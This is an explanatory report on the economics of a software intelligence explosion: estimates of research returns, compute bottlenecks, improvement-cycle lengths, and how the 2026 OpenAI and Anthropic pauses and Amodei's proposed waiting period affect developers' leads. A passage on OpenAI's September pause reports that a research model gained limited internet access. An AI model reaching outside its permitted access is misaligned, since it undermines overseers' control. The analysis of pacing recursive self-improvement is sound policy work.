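The second explanation is that some algorithms save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. Epoch AI describes experiments by Gundlach and colleagues that compared the Transformer with an older type of network, the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a very small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run with 30 times as much compute. Extending the same trend to the largest models in the study gives an advantage of more than 20,000 times, most of it from two innovations.

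A developer that adopted the Transformer and then enlarged its training runs every year would have recorded rising software efficiency without inventing anything more. These gains would stop if compute were fixed, which is a serious objection to using past progress to estimate r.

One reply is that the experiments were tiny, and the result for large models comes from extending the trend across five orders of magnitude of compute. Ho also notes that AI capabilities kept improving in the year before he wrote, when training compute grew little. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they were planning larger runs, and that they might look for different ones if compute stopped growing. The simulation also partly accounts for the problem, since the step from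 3 to 1.7 in the table uses an estimate of progress at a fixed level of performance.

Ho thinks the net effect on the chance of an intelligence explosion is unclear. Faster measured progress raises the estimate of r, but dependence on scale reduces how much of that progress would continue if compute were fixed.

### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

In the estimates so far, a better AI researcher is equivalent to some number of ordinary ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, an October 2026 paper by Karthik Tadepalli, argues instead that no number of first-year students would equal one exceptional researcher. It therefore separates capability (the share of research tasks AI can do at all) from efficiency (how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of compute).

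Progress accelerates in this model only if the range of tasks AI can do and the efficiency with which it runs both improve fast enough. Suppose AI does 90 percent of the tasks and people do the rest. If every task is essential, unlimited AI labour can make research at most ten times as fast, because people still have to do a tenth of the work. If instead AI learns to do more tasks but needs as much computing power to run as before, the company has to spread the same chips over more work.

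The returns on efficiency are the same kind of ratio as r. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and the research workforce about 2.4-fold, which gives returns of 1.07, with a 95 percent range from 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon calculated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of its growth to software. Based on the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. The resulting returns on capability are 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

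Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of the paper's random draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover weak and conflicting evidence. A more robust finding is that efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of draws. Knowing exactly how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs exactly would together.

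If r is 1.07, the gap caused by a delay grows very little over time. With λ at 1 and efficiency growing 2.5-fold a year, a six-week delay creates a 1.11-fold gap in efficiency at first, which grows to about 1.16-fold after five years. This calculation excludes any jump in the pace of progress when AI takes over the research.

The main reply is that the model leaves out some of the ways progress could accelerate most. It always leaves some tasks to people, so it cannot describe full automation. It also treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any person as just a cheaper way of doing that task. Forethought's simulation gives such improvements extra weight, which is one reason its r is higher. When Forethought counted only savings in the cost of running AI, it got a range of 1 to 2 before allowing for fixed compute or the loss of easier improvements. That range is closer to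 Tadepalli's result.

### Temporary and narrow acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues describe two further ways in which the loop could weaken. First, AI may help with only some of the algorithms a model needs. If it cuts the cost of one part of training to almost nothing but leaves another part unchanged, the second part soon accounts for nearly all the cost and progress stalls. Second, some improvements have a low ceiling. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity can become at most twice as fast. In either case, software could improve rapidly for a while but stall well before it reaches the kind of ceiling Forethought has in mind.

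The acceleration could also stay narrow. AI might become very good at tasks with a quick, clear test of success, such as making code run faster, without improving as much at work that matters more to the economy. A developer that lost six weeks could then fall far behind in optimising algorithms but only slightly behind in the abilities its customers pay for. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. They add that a narrow system might still discover something generally useful, such as a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples.

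### How much AI speeds up research now

These arguments mostly concern what would happen after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether AI already helps enough for progress to accelerate without more people or compute. In their model, three numbers multiplied together have to exceed 1:

- the growth in efficiency that comes from a given growth in research effort
- the gain in capability from a given gain in efficiency
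- the gain in research effort from a given gain in capability

They estimate that each doubling of research inputs doubles efficiency, since both have roughly tripled each year. To estimate how much efficiency gains add to research effort, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score for AI models. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to that score. For progress to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to double research effort, so each point has to raise it by about 15 percent.

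Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies of engineering work had not clearly shown any productivity gain from AI. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, or about 9 percent per point, though Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Reaching 15 percent per point would have required a more than ninefold gain. In METR's survey in early 2026, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 percent per point over the same 16 points.

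By this calculation, the leading developers were still below the threshold. Chan and colleagues cite the calculation to support their judgement that an intelligence explosion has not begun. But 9 percent is an average over more than a year in which AI went from a minor aid to writing most of the code. The latest points could be worth much more than the first, and Cunningham and colleagues think the value of each point has been rising. The fourfold figure also predates systems such as GPT-6.

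A fourfold gain in staff productivity speeds up AI progress by less than four times, because research also needs compute. If thinking and compute contribute equally, as Forethought's simulation assumes, researchers who work four times as fast make software progress about twice as fast, and METR's range corresponds to a speed-up of 1.2 to 1.4 times. The simulation's lowest value for the jump in speed at full automation is 2, so today's developers would be at or below the bottom of its starting range.

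Other measurements show that AI is doing more of the work, but not how much this speeds it up. Anthropic divided its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each. From this, it estimated that AI did 26 percent of the work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision. In an earlier comparison, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025. However, GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

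OpenAI also reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research. It also means research inputs may now be growing faster than their calculation assumes. If efficiency growth has not sped up to match, the return on research is lower than 1 and the threshold is higher than 15 percent.

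## Would a fixed supply of computing power hold progress back?

Most estimates of r treat research as the work of people, or of the AI systems that replace them, but AI research also needs experiments. To test a new training method, a researcher usually has to train one model with it and one without it, and compare the two. These experiments use compute that the company also needs to train its main models and, once AI does the research, to run the AI researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers and compute limit each other, because researchers need compute to learn which of their ideas work, and compute is no use for experiments without researchers to supply ideas worth testing.

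Suppose a company's chips can run 100 experiments a day, and its staff think of 100 that are worth running. AI then gives it ten times as many researchers, who think of 1,000. The chips can still run only 100, so most ideas have to wait. Progress speeds up somewhat, because the researchers can pick the best 100 ideas, design each experiment more carefully and end unpromising ones early. But it speeds up less than tenfold, and adding more researchers helps less and less.

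Some experiments also have to be large. Anson Ho of Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good in small models but not in large ones. Conversely, training a model to reason before it answers would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, but became very important with much larger models.

### Labour and compute as two inputs

Economists describe such cases with a production function, a formula for how much a given combination of inputs produces. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu put research effort, F, in the place of labour in the research equation:

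dA/dt = δ × F^λ × A^(1−β)

F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour, and γ is the weight of compute relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, compute sets a limit that no amount of labour can overcome. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), which has no upper limit but gives smaller gains from labour.

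The table shows how much faster progress becomes when labour grows and compute stays fixed. Labour and compute have equal weights, and λ is 1.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times as fast | 2,550 times | No limit |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times | No limit |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 15 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times | 2 times |

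When σ is 2, the formula is (½√K + ½√L)². If K is 1 and L is 100, this gives (0.5 + 5)², or about 30. When σ is 0.5, the formula is 2/(1/K + 1/L), and the same values give 2/1.01, or 1.98. The second case resembles a project that needs a month of thinking followed by a month of computing. Even if the thinking takes no time, the project takes a month.

The value of σ also affects how large r must be for progress to keep accelerating. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies and r must be above 1. If σ is 1, r multiplied by the weight of labour must be above 1. Tadepalli uses a formula in which σ is 1, with a weight of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. With these weights, ten times as many researchers make progress about 3.5 times as fast, and r must be above 1.8 for progress to accelerate, which is higher than Chan and colleagues' average of 1.4.

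If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if new ideas become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an intelligence explosion without help from AI. Progress could still become much faster than it is now, but only up to the limit that compute sets.

### Estimating σ from company spending

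Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined staff and compute between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. A company minimizing its research costs will use more of whichever input has become cheaper, and σ measures how strongly it responds. When wages double relative to the price of compute, the company will use four times as much compute per employee if σ is 2, but only about 1.4 times as much if σ is 0.5.

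Compute became much cheaper relative to wages during those years. The companies responded by using so much more of it that wages made up a smaller share of their costs. Whitfill and Wu's first model therefore gives a σ of 2.58, which would make labour a good substitute for compute.

Their second model uses the number of experiments instead of the amount of compute. It assumes that experiments must grow in size in proportion to the largest training runs, so the number a company can run depends on its research compute divided by its training compute. Training runs grew so fast that the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of compute became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that extra staff could not replace them. This model gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the theory but statistically indistinguishable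 from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the number of experiments also grew.

Better algorithms don't remove the limit in the second model. Algorithms that make an experiment twice as efficient do the same for the largest training run, so the experiment has to represent a more capable model. Chan and colleagues accept that a software intelligence explosion would be impossible if experiments have to grow in this way, but they say nobody yet knows whether experiments do.

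Neither estimate is reliable. If the first model were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed σ, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to −0.10. The second model has a serious data problem because Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute each company used for research. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant from year to year, although that number is one of the two inputs the model is supposed to study. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

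The first estimate also varies with the method. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it to 1.49, and calculating compute prices differently lowers it to 0.89. A value of 0.89 implies a limit on speed because it is below 1, but with equal weights for labour and compute that limit would be around 300 times the starting speed. For anyone worried about short delays, how far σ is below 1 therefore matters more than whether it is below 1.

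### Whether small experiments are enough

Tom Davidson answered the general argument a few months before Whitfill and Wu's study, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). That argument was based on American manufacturing, where one study estimated a σ of 0.7 between labour and capital such as machinery. If the same σ applied to AI research, with equal weights, progress could never become more than about six times as fast. Estimates from the wider economy give limits between 2 and 100 times.

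Davidson finds it implausible that fixed computing power would limit the speed-up to less than tenfold. The economic estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion could change it by many thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. And AI researchers can test an idea on a much smaller model, which has no equivalent in a washing machine factory. Davidson also cites a survey in which eight AI researchers imagined that every researcher at a company became as good as its best one. Their median guess was that progress would become six times as fast.

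Davidson also argues that research needs experiments rather than compute as such, and that better software makes experiments cheaper. When efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability. A sceptic could reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count. Davidson offers two answers:

- Researchers may learn to predict how a method will work in a large model from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of a company's compute.
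- Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-full-size experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade. If they were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and it did not.

The second answer is strong evidence against a σ close to zero, because if σ were that low, running fewer experiments would have slowed progress no matter how many researchers there were. It is weaker evidence against a σ of 0.7 or 0.8, because the research workforce was growing quickly and could have made up for some of the lost experiments.

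On the first answer, Chan and colleagues note that developers can already make some predictions from very small models by training a series of models of increasing size, measuring how performance changes with compute, and extending the trend. Researchers could also work on improving these predictions. But Paino's remark suggests that many individual ideas do not follow such trends. If compute stopped growing, researchers would at least design for training runs of a constant size, which should make it easier to learn which small tests are informative.

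Forethought concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and that compute would probably not hold back a software intelligence explosion until its later stages. Under the formula, a thousand times the labour would make progress 32 times as fast if σ is 1, but only about 10 times as fast if σ is 0.83.

Davidson estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that software improvements produce a 100,000-fold gain in under a year with no new hardware. Ho expects compute to be a strong constraint but still gives about a 15 percent chance to a gain of that size. They disagree much more about the most likely outcome than about the chance of an extreme one.

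Fixed compute could also slow progress because some algorithms save more compute in larger training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts this but expects the effect to be small. In his invented example, a company uses three times as much compute for its 2026 model as for its 2025 model. Matching the 2026 model with the old algorithms would have taken 3.3 times the compute the company used for it. At the 2025 scale, the new algorithms would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 2.5. Using the lower figure would reduce an r of 1.4 to just under 1.1.

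The error would be much larger if the company compared algorithms across many years of growing compute. Davidson guesses that companies compare them every few months and asks them to publish the figures that would show whether he is right.

### What happens when compute grows more slowly

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the case in which progress in algorithms depends only on experiment compute. In that case, the growth rate of METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, is proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute grows half as fast, a time horizon that used to double every seven months doubles every 14 months.

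OpenAI projects that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. In the model, that slowdown would delay AI that completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. AI that completes them 80 percent of the time would arrive seven years later than the earlier trend suggests.

To check part of their model, Whitfill and colleagues compared AI models of different sizes from two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, developers had used nearly the same methods and data but different amounts of compute. Task length rose with training compute at similar rates in both families. This supports the link between training compute and capability, but it does not show that research labour is unimportant. Whitfill and colleagues assume that it is unimportant, and they acknowledge that this assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion.

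Chan and colleagues report that the time horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024. For the model to stay accurate, research compute would have to be growing more than twice as fast as before. If it is not growing that fast, something else, such as AI labour, must explain part of the acceleration.

A 2026 simulation estimated how much a company's AI progress would slow if it suddenly lost most of its compute. It used a modified version of the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model in which both labour and compute contribute to research. It compared a company whose compute stopped growing with one that also lost nine tenths of its compute for experiments, AI researchers and training. In the median case, the second company took about six times as long to get from one level of capability to the next, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8 times.

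The slowdown is less than tenfold because research effort falls by less than compute does. But a company with fewer chips also needs better software to reach the same capability, and better software is harder to develop. Suppose a tenfold cut in compute reduces research effort 3.6-fold, and β is 1. With a tenth of the chips and six times as long to use them, the company needs software about 1.7 times as efficient to reach each level of capability. Multiplying 3.6 by 1.7 gives the sixfold slowdown.

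The result depends heavily on how much compute matters in research, which the model's designers estimated by polling AI researchers. Compute caps appeal to people who want to slow AI down because limiting compute would have a large effect. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), for example, proposes such a cap.

### Algorithms and compute at Anthropic

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, released figures that make compute look less important. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 computing operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic has clarified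 that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

Kaplan nevertheless called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because researchers need compute both to train the final model and to find the algorithms that make that training so efficient. If a company's total compute grows while its largest training runs stay about the same size, it can run more experiments close to full size. Whitfill and Wu's second model would predict rapid progress in algorithms in that case. Kaplan's figures are good evidence that progress does not need ever larger training runs, but they do not show that it could continue without more compute for experiments.

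Tadepalli makes a related argument in response to METR, which attributes 80 percent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute as well. After allowing for this, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI itself. His argument is based on Anthropic's incentives, so figures on its actual research compute could change the result. If he is right, much of the recent acceleration would not have happened with fixed compute.

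### What a compute limit does to a gap

Suppose compute limits two identical developers equally, and extra AI labour no longer helps either. Their research effort then stays constant while improvements keep getting harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of software efficiency takes twice as long as the one before. So if one developer stops for six weeks, the resulting capability gap shrinks over time.

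If efficiency is growing sixfold a year when the developers reach this limit, a six-week stop leaves the leader with 1.21 times the follower's efficiency. That ratio falls to 1.08 a year after the stop began and to 1.02 after five years.

However, the limit could be well above today's pace. Suppose automation makes progress ten times as fast before compute prevents further acceleration. A six-week stop at that point opens a roughly threefold gap, which shrinks to a factor of 1.12 a year after the stop began. So a compute limit prevents a gap from growing indefinitely, but the gap starts small only if the limit takes effect before progress speeds up much.

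If compute keeps growing, the follower can also make up lost time. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, software efficiency depends on all the experiments a developer has run. When compute grows exponentially, recent experiments soon outnumber the ones the follower missed. If compute doubles every seven months and λ and β are both 1, a six-week stop by the follower leaves the leader's software about 15 percent more efficient than the follower's. Seven months later the difference is about 7 percent, and it keeps halving every seven months.

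These results assume that the developers have equal compute. A rival with more chips could run more experiments and would have a higher limit. The results also assume that the delayed developer's chips sit idle, but a company that postpones a large training run can use those chips for experiments instead. A rule that stopped its experiments would set it back much further, even if all its researchers kept working.

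## How does the length of each improvement cycle change the cost of a delay?

Even with plenty of chips, a developer has to train, test and install an improved AI system before it can help with research. In the research equation, every improvement adds to the AI workforce immediately, so efficiency rises along a smooth curve. Ord argues that progress comes in steps, because each turn of the feedback loop takes time. He calls the length of a turn the generation time, by analogy with population growth, where the term means the average age of parents when their children are born.

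Ord compares the loop to a microphone that picks up its own speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, which is short enough for a smooth equation to describe the sound well. In AI development the steps can last months, and then a smooth equation can be badly wrong.

### When growth can reach a vertical asymptote

Suppose the first turn of the loop takes a year, the second six months, the third three months, and so on. In years, the total is

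1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 2

The developer would complete infinitely many turns within two years, so efficiency could rise to infinity at a definite date. Ord traces this idea to Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers running on the chips they were improving. If the first doubling of chip speed took two years, the second would take one year and the third six months, and the whole series would take four years.

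If the turns instead take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the generation time still falls towards zero, but the total time grows without limit. The first four turns take just over two years, the first 83 take five years, and the first 12,000 or so take ten. At any date the developer has completed a finite number of turns, so efficiency is still finite.

Ord proves that an asymptote requires the generation times to add up to a finite total and the improvements to add up to an infinite one. If generation times follow the series 1, 1/2, 1/3, and so on, there is no asymptote, however large each improvement is. If they shrink very slightly faster than that, there can be an asymptote even when each improvement is smaller than the last.

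This is a stricter condition than r above 1, and knowing how quickly efficiency doubles is not enough to tell whether a developer meets it. Suppose every turn takes three months, and successive turns multiply software efficiency by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling time falls from three months to about 11 days, but there is no asymptote because each turn still takes three months. The capability gap between a developer and a competitor one turn behind would still grow from a factor of 2 to a factor of 256. So Ord's result removes the infinite gap that the formula for a one-off delay eventually produces, but very large gaps remain possible.

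### What a minimum cycle length does to a gap

Ord expects generation times to reach a minimum, although some loops are already very short. An AI system can take only seconds to rewrite the program that gives it tools and instructions. But such a program is a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, and Ord expects the gains from rewriting it to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

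He divides the resulting path into four phases. Phase 0 is exponential growth at human speed. In phase 1, the generation time falls and growth accelerates. Phase 2 is exponential growth at machine speed, with the generation time at its minimum, and phase 3 is the final plateau.

To see how the gap changes in phases 1 and 2, suppose each turn doubles efficiency. The first turn takes 16 weeks, the second takes 8, the third takes 4, and every later one takes 2, the minimum. A second developer follows the same path but starts six weeks later.

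| Weeks since the leader started | Turns completed by the leader | Turns completed by the follower | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 24 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 28 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 32 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| 34 | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| 40 | 9 | 6 | 8 |

From week 32, the follower stays three turns behind, because three two-week turns fit in six weeks. Both developers now grow at the same constant rate, so the gap stops widening. Without a floor on generation time, that time would keep halving, and the gap would be 32-fold shortly before week 32 and keep growing.

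A longer minimum time per turn leaves a smaller gap between the leader and the follower. If no turn could take less than six weeks, the follower would end up one turn behind, with half the leader's efficiency. In general, the gap in phase 2 is the improvement per turn raised to a power equal to the delay divided by the generation time.

The gap stops widening only if each turn continues to bring the same proportional improvement. Ord finds this plausible but does not derive it.

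### Could training runs set the minimum?

Training new models is the most likely limit on how short each cycle can get. Chan and colleagues call training runs, which can take three months or more, the most significant of the slow processes in AI research. Training runs have also been getting longer, which works against a fast loop. Epoch AI found in July 2025 that training times had grown about 1.4-fold a year across 38 large language models released after 2020.

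But developers chose to make training runs longer, and faster progress would give them a reason to shorten them. A developer that starts training today must use today's chips and methods. If it waits, it can start with better ones but has less time to train before any given release date. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile if, each year, algorithms improve threefold and chips provide 1.35 times as much computing per dollar.

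Dividing 1 by the combined continuous growth rate reproduces this estimate. The two rates are about 1.1 and 0.3 a year, and 1/1.4 of a year is 8.6 months. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the same calculation would give about a month. The three-month length of the run therefore depends partly on the current pace of progress, but this does not show that a good model could be trained in a month.

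A developer has to give up some capability to shorten a training run without using more chips. Tom Davidson of Forethought explains in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that when training becomes twice as efficient, a developer can train a smarter model in the same time or an equally smart one in half the time. He estimates that software normally has to double about five times before the pace of research doubles. If training also has to become twice as fast, software has to double a sixth time to shorten the runs, so acceleration takes about 20 percent longer.

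If growth starts at sixfold a year, that change would postpone when progress becomes ten times as fast from about two and a half years to three. At that point, a developer six weeks behind would face a 5.9-fold gap instead of a 5.6-fold one. So if training runs can keep getting shorter, the need to retrain postpones the large gap without making it smaller.

Retraining has a bigger effect if automation arrives suddenly, before developers have shortened their training runs. Davidson tested this case in a spreadsheet model. Software initially doubles about once a month, and the first automated researcher took 100 days to train. The developer either applies better algorithms instantly or spends half its compute on continuing to train the model. In a typical case, software reaches the asymptote after 5 months with instant application and 16 months with continued training. If the first training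 run takes 30 days instead of 100, the 16 months fall to 10.

Both calculations allow training to speed up indefinitely. The 20 percent figure also assumes that a developer can always finish a run sooner by dividing it among enough chips. Forethought acknowledges that the slowdown could be much greater if this isn't possible.

Developers can also avoid new training runs by improving an existing model, for example through further training on specific skills, better tools or cheaper ways to run it. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far such methods can go. A developer might improve one model quickly several times and then need a long run to make further progress. A gap would then widen in bursts.

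### Stopping once and waiting in every cycle

If a delay recurs in every improvement cycle, the total time lost depends on the number of cycles. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, ridicules Anthropic's 14-day wait by supposing that six more generations of Claude models lie ahead once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would add up to at most 84 days.

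The simplest recurring delay is a full halt. If a turn takes T days of work and all work then stops for D days, each turn takes T + D days. The growth rate falls by

D / (T + D)

A 14-day halt reduces the growth rate by about 13 percent (14/104) when the improvement cycle is 90 days long, and by half when it is 14 days long.

A full halt also means that each generation takes at least D days, however fast the developer becomes. The generation times therefore cannot add up to a finite total, so by Ord's theorem, growth cannot reach a vertical asymptote.

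The waiting period that Amodei proposes is milder, because the developer may continue its research with older models. Ord gives an equation for feedback that arrives late, which one can adapt to this case. If r is 1, compute is fixed and a developer always works with the AI it had D days ago, then

dA/dt = k × A(t−D)

Here k is the growth rate without any wait, and A(t−D) is software efficiency D days earlier. Efficiency settles into exponential growth at a lower rate, s, which satisfies

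s = k × e^(−s×D)

At sixfold growth a year, the growth rate without a delay, k, is about 1.79. With a 14-day wait, the growth rate, s, is 1.68, about 6 percent lower, so efficiency grows 5.4-fold a year instead of sixfold. The loss is small because the AI workforce of two weeks earlier was only 6 percent less productive than the current one. If k were ten times larger, the workforce of two weeks earlier would be 36 percent less productive than the current one, so the growth rate would fall by 36 percent.

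The table gives the reduction in the growth rate for the waits that Anthropic has adopted and that Amodei wants the law to require.

| Length of each wait | Full halt, 90-day cycle | Full halt, 14-day cycle | Older models, sixfold growth a year | Older models, progress ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 13% | 50% | 6% | 36% |
| 60 days | 40% | 81% | 21% | 65% |
| 90 days | 50% | 87% | 27% | 72% |

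In the delayed equation, progress is smooth, as though a slightly better model appeared every day. When models arrive in separate generations, the time lost to a delay depends on how much better each model is than the last. At sixfold growth a year, a model from a 90-day cycle is about 1.56 times as efficient as its predecessor. A developer that has to use the predecessor for 14 days works at 64 percent of full speed and loses five days of work, which lengthens the cycle by 5 to 6 percent.

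If progress became ten times as fast and cycles still took 90 days, each model would be about 83 times as efficient as the one before. Research with the older model would then be little better than a full halt. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Gould and Bostock (2026) simulate a delay and attribute its modest effect to the older model being "only slightly behind". That explanation holds only if the steps between models are small.

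Some evidence suggests that developers switch to other models when they cannot use their best one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company restricted work on its Astra model in August because of possible dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models in one type of training fell by 59 percent, and other models took up about 85 percent of what this freed. These figures don't measure how much useful research the reassigned computing power produced. And the restriction applied to training and experiments on Astra, whereas Amodei's rule concerns using a new model to improve later ones.

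### What each kind of delay does to a lead

If only one of two otherwise identical developers observes a recurring delay, it falls further behind every cycle, whereas the gap in clock time stays fixed after a one-off delay. Under the delayed equation with sixfold growth a year, a developer that observes a 14-day waiting period is about three and a half weeks behind after one year and seven weeks behind after two. It takes about 21 months to fall as far behind as a single six-week stop would put it. If it instead halts completely for 14 days in every 90-day cycle, it is eight weeks behind after a year.

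When a short wait is repeated throughout the feedback loop, the capability gap grows even without any acceleration. After two years, the rival's software is 1.25 times as efficient as the delayed developer's, and the ratio continues to rise. If progress is ten times as fast, the rival's software is about five times as efficient after three months. A developer worried about its position therefore loses more from a short wait repeated throughout a fast feedback loop than from one much longer interruption.

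If the developer that waits is the leader, its lead shrinks instead. A three-month lead over an otherwise identical rival would last about four years if waiting reduced the leader's growth rate by 6 percent, but only about eight months if waiting reduced it by 36 percent.

When both developers have to wait, the follower does not gain on the leader. If a law halves both growth rates from the same date, the ratio of their efficiencies stays the same, but the follower needs twice as long to reach the leader's current level. A six-week lead therefore becomes a twelve-week lead.

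All these effects depend on the generation time, which AI companies do not have to publish. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report it, especially for the main stage of training and later reinforcement learning. Without that figure, a regulator could not tell whether a 14-day halt would slow a company by an eighth or by half.

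## What have the pauses of 2026 and simulations shown about the cost of delay?

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted work on their most capable models in the second half of 2026. These interruptions show which work a company stops and which it continues, but not how much progress it loses, because nobody can observe how fast the company would have moved without the pause. The main estimates of that loss come from a single forecasting model.

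### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). That month, it also restricted work on its Astra model, and most of the chips this freed went to other models.

OpenAI paused more of its work in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It halted both training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It has since removed live internet access from frontier training, and it now reviews each model before staff may use it and again before release. Those reviews could eventually take more time than the 11-day halt, because they recur with every model.

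Late in September, OpenAI also cancelled the release of its latest model over safety concerns. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release together set the company back by weeks to months. Cancelling a release deprives a company of revenue and user feedback, but it does not in itself prevent the company from using the model in its own research.

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Smaller-scale research continued,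 and customers kept access to the existing models. But *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees away from the teams that advance its models. Moving them could slow Anthropic more than starting one training run late.

Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" among rivals a few months apart holds only if waiting six weeks for a training run means losing six weeks of progress. It also assumes competitors kept going at full speed. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought OpenAI's safety problems had slowed it by about as much that autumn. If so, the two companies' relative positions changed less.

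Another commenter asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Amodei's statement that the run was due to start in November counts against this, but outsiders cannot check the original schedule.

### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's proposed speed limit is meant to separate ordinary uses of AI in research from what he calls "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). For years, AI companies have used models for tasks such as writing code to filter training data. Under full RSI, each model would build its successor without human intervention or understanding.

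The legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities, and a government agency could extend it substantially. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei comparing the rule to a control rod, which limits the speed of a nuclear reaction.

Anthropic's voluntary 14-day version covers each model that advances the frontier of capabilities. Anthropic may still use the new model for safety research during the wait. Häggström criticises Amodei for not adopting the longer wait unless OpenAI and other competitors do the same. He thinks a company should accept what it loses by waiting alone if its work might destroy the world.

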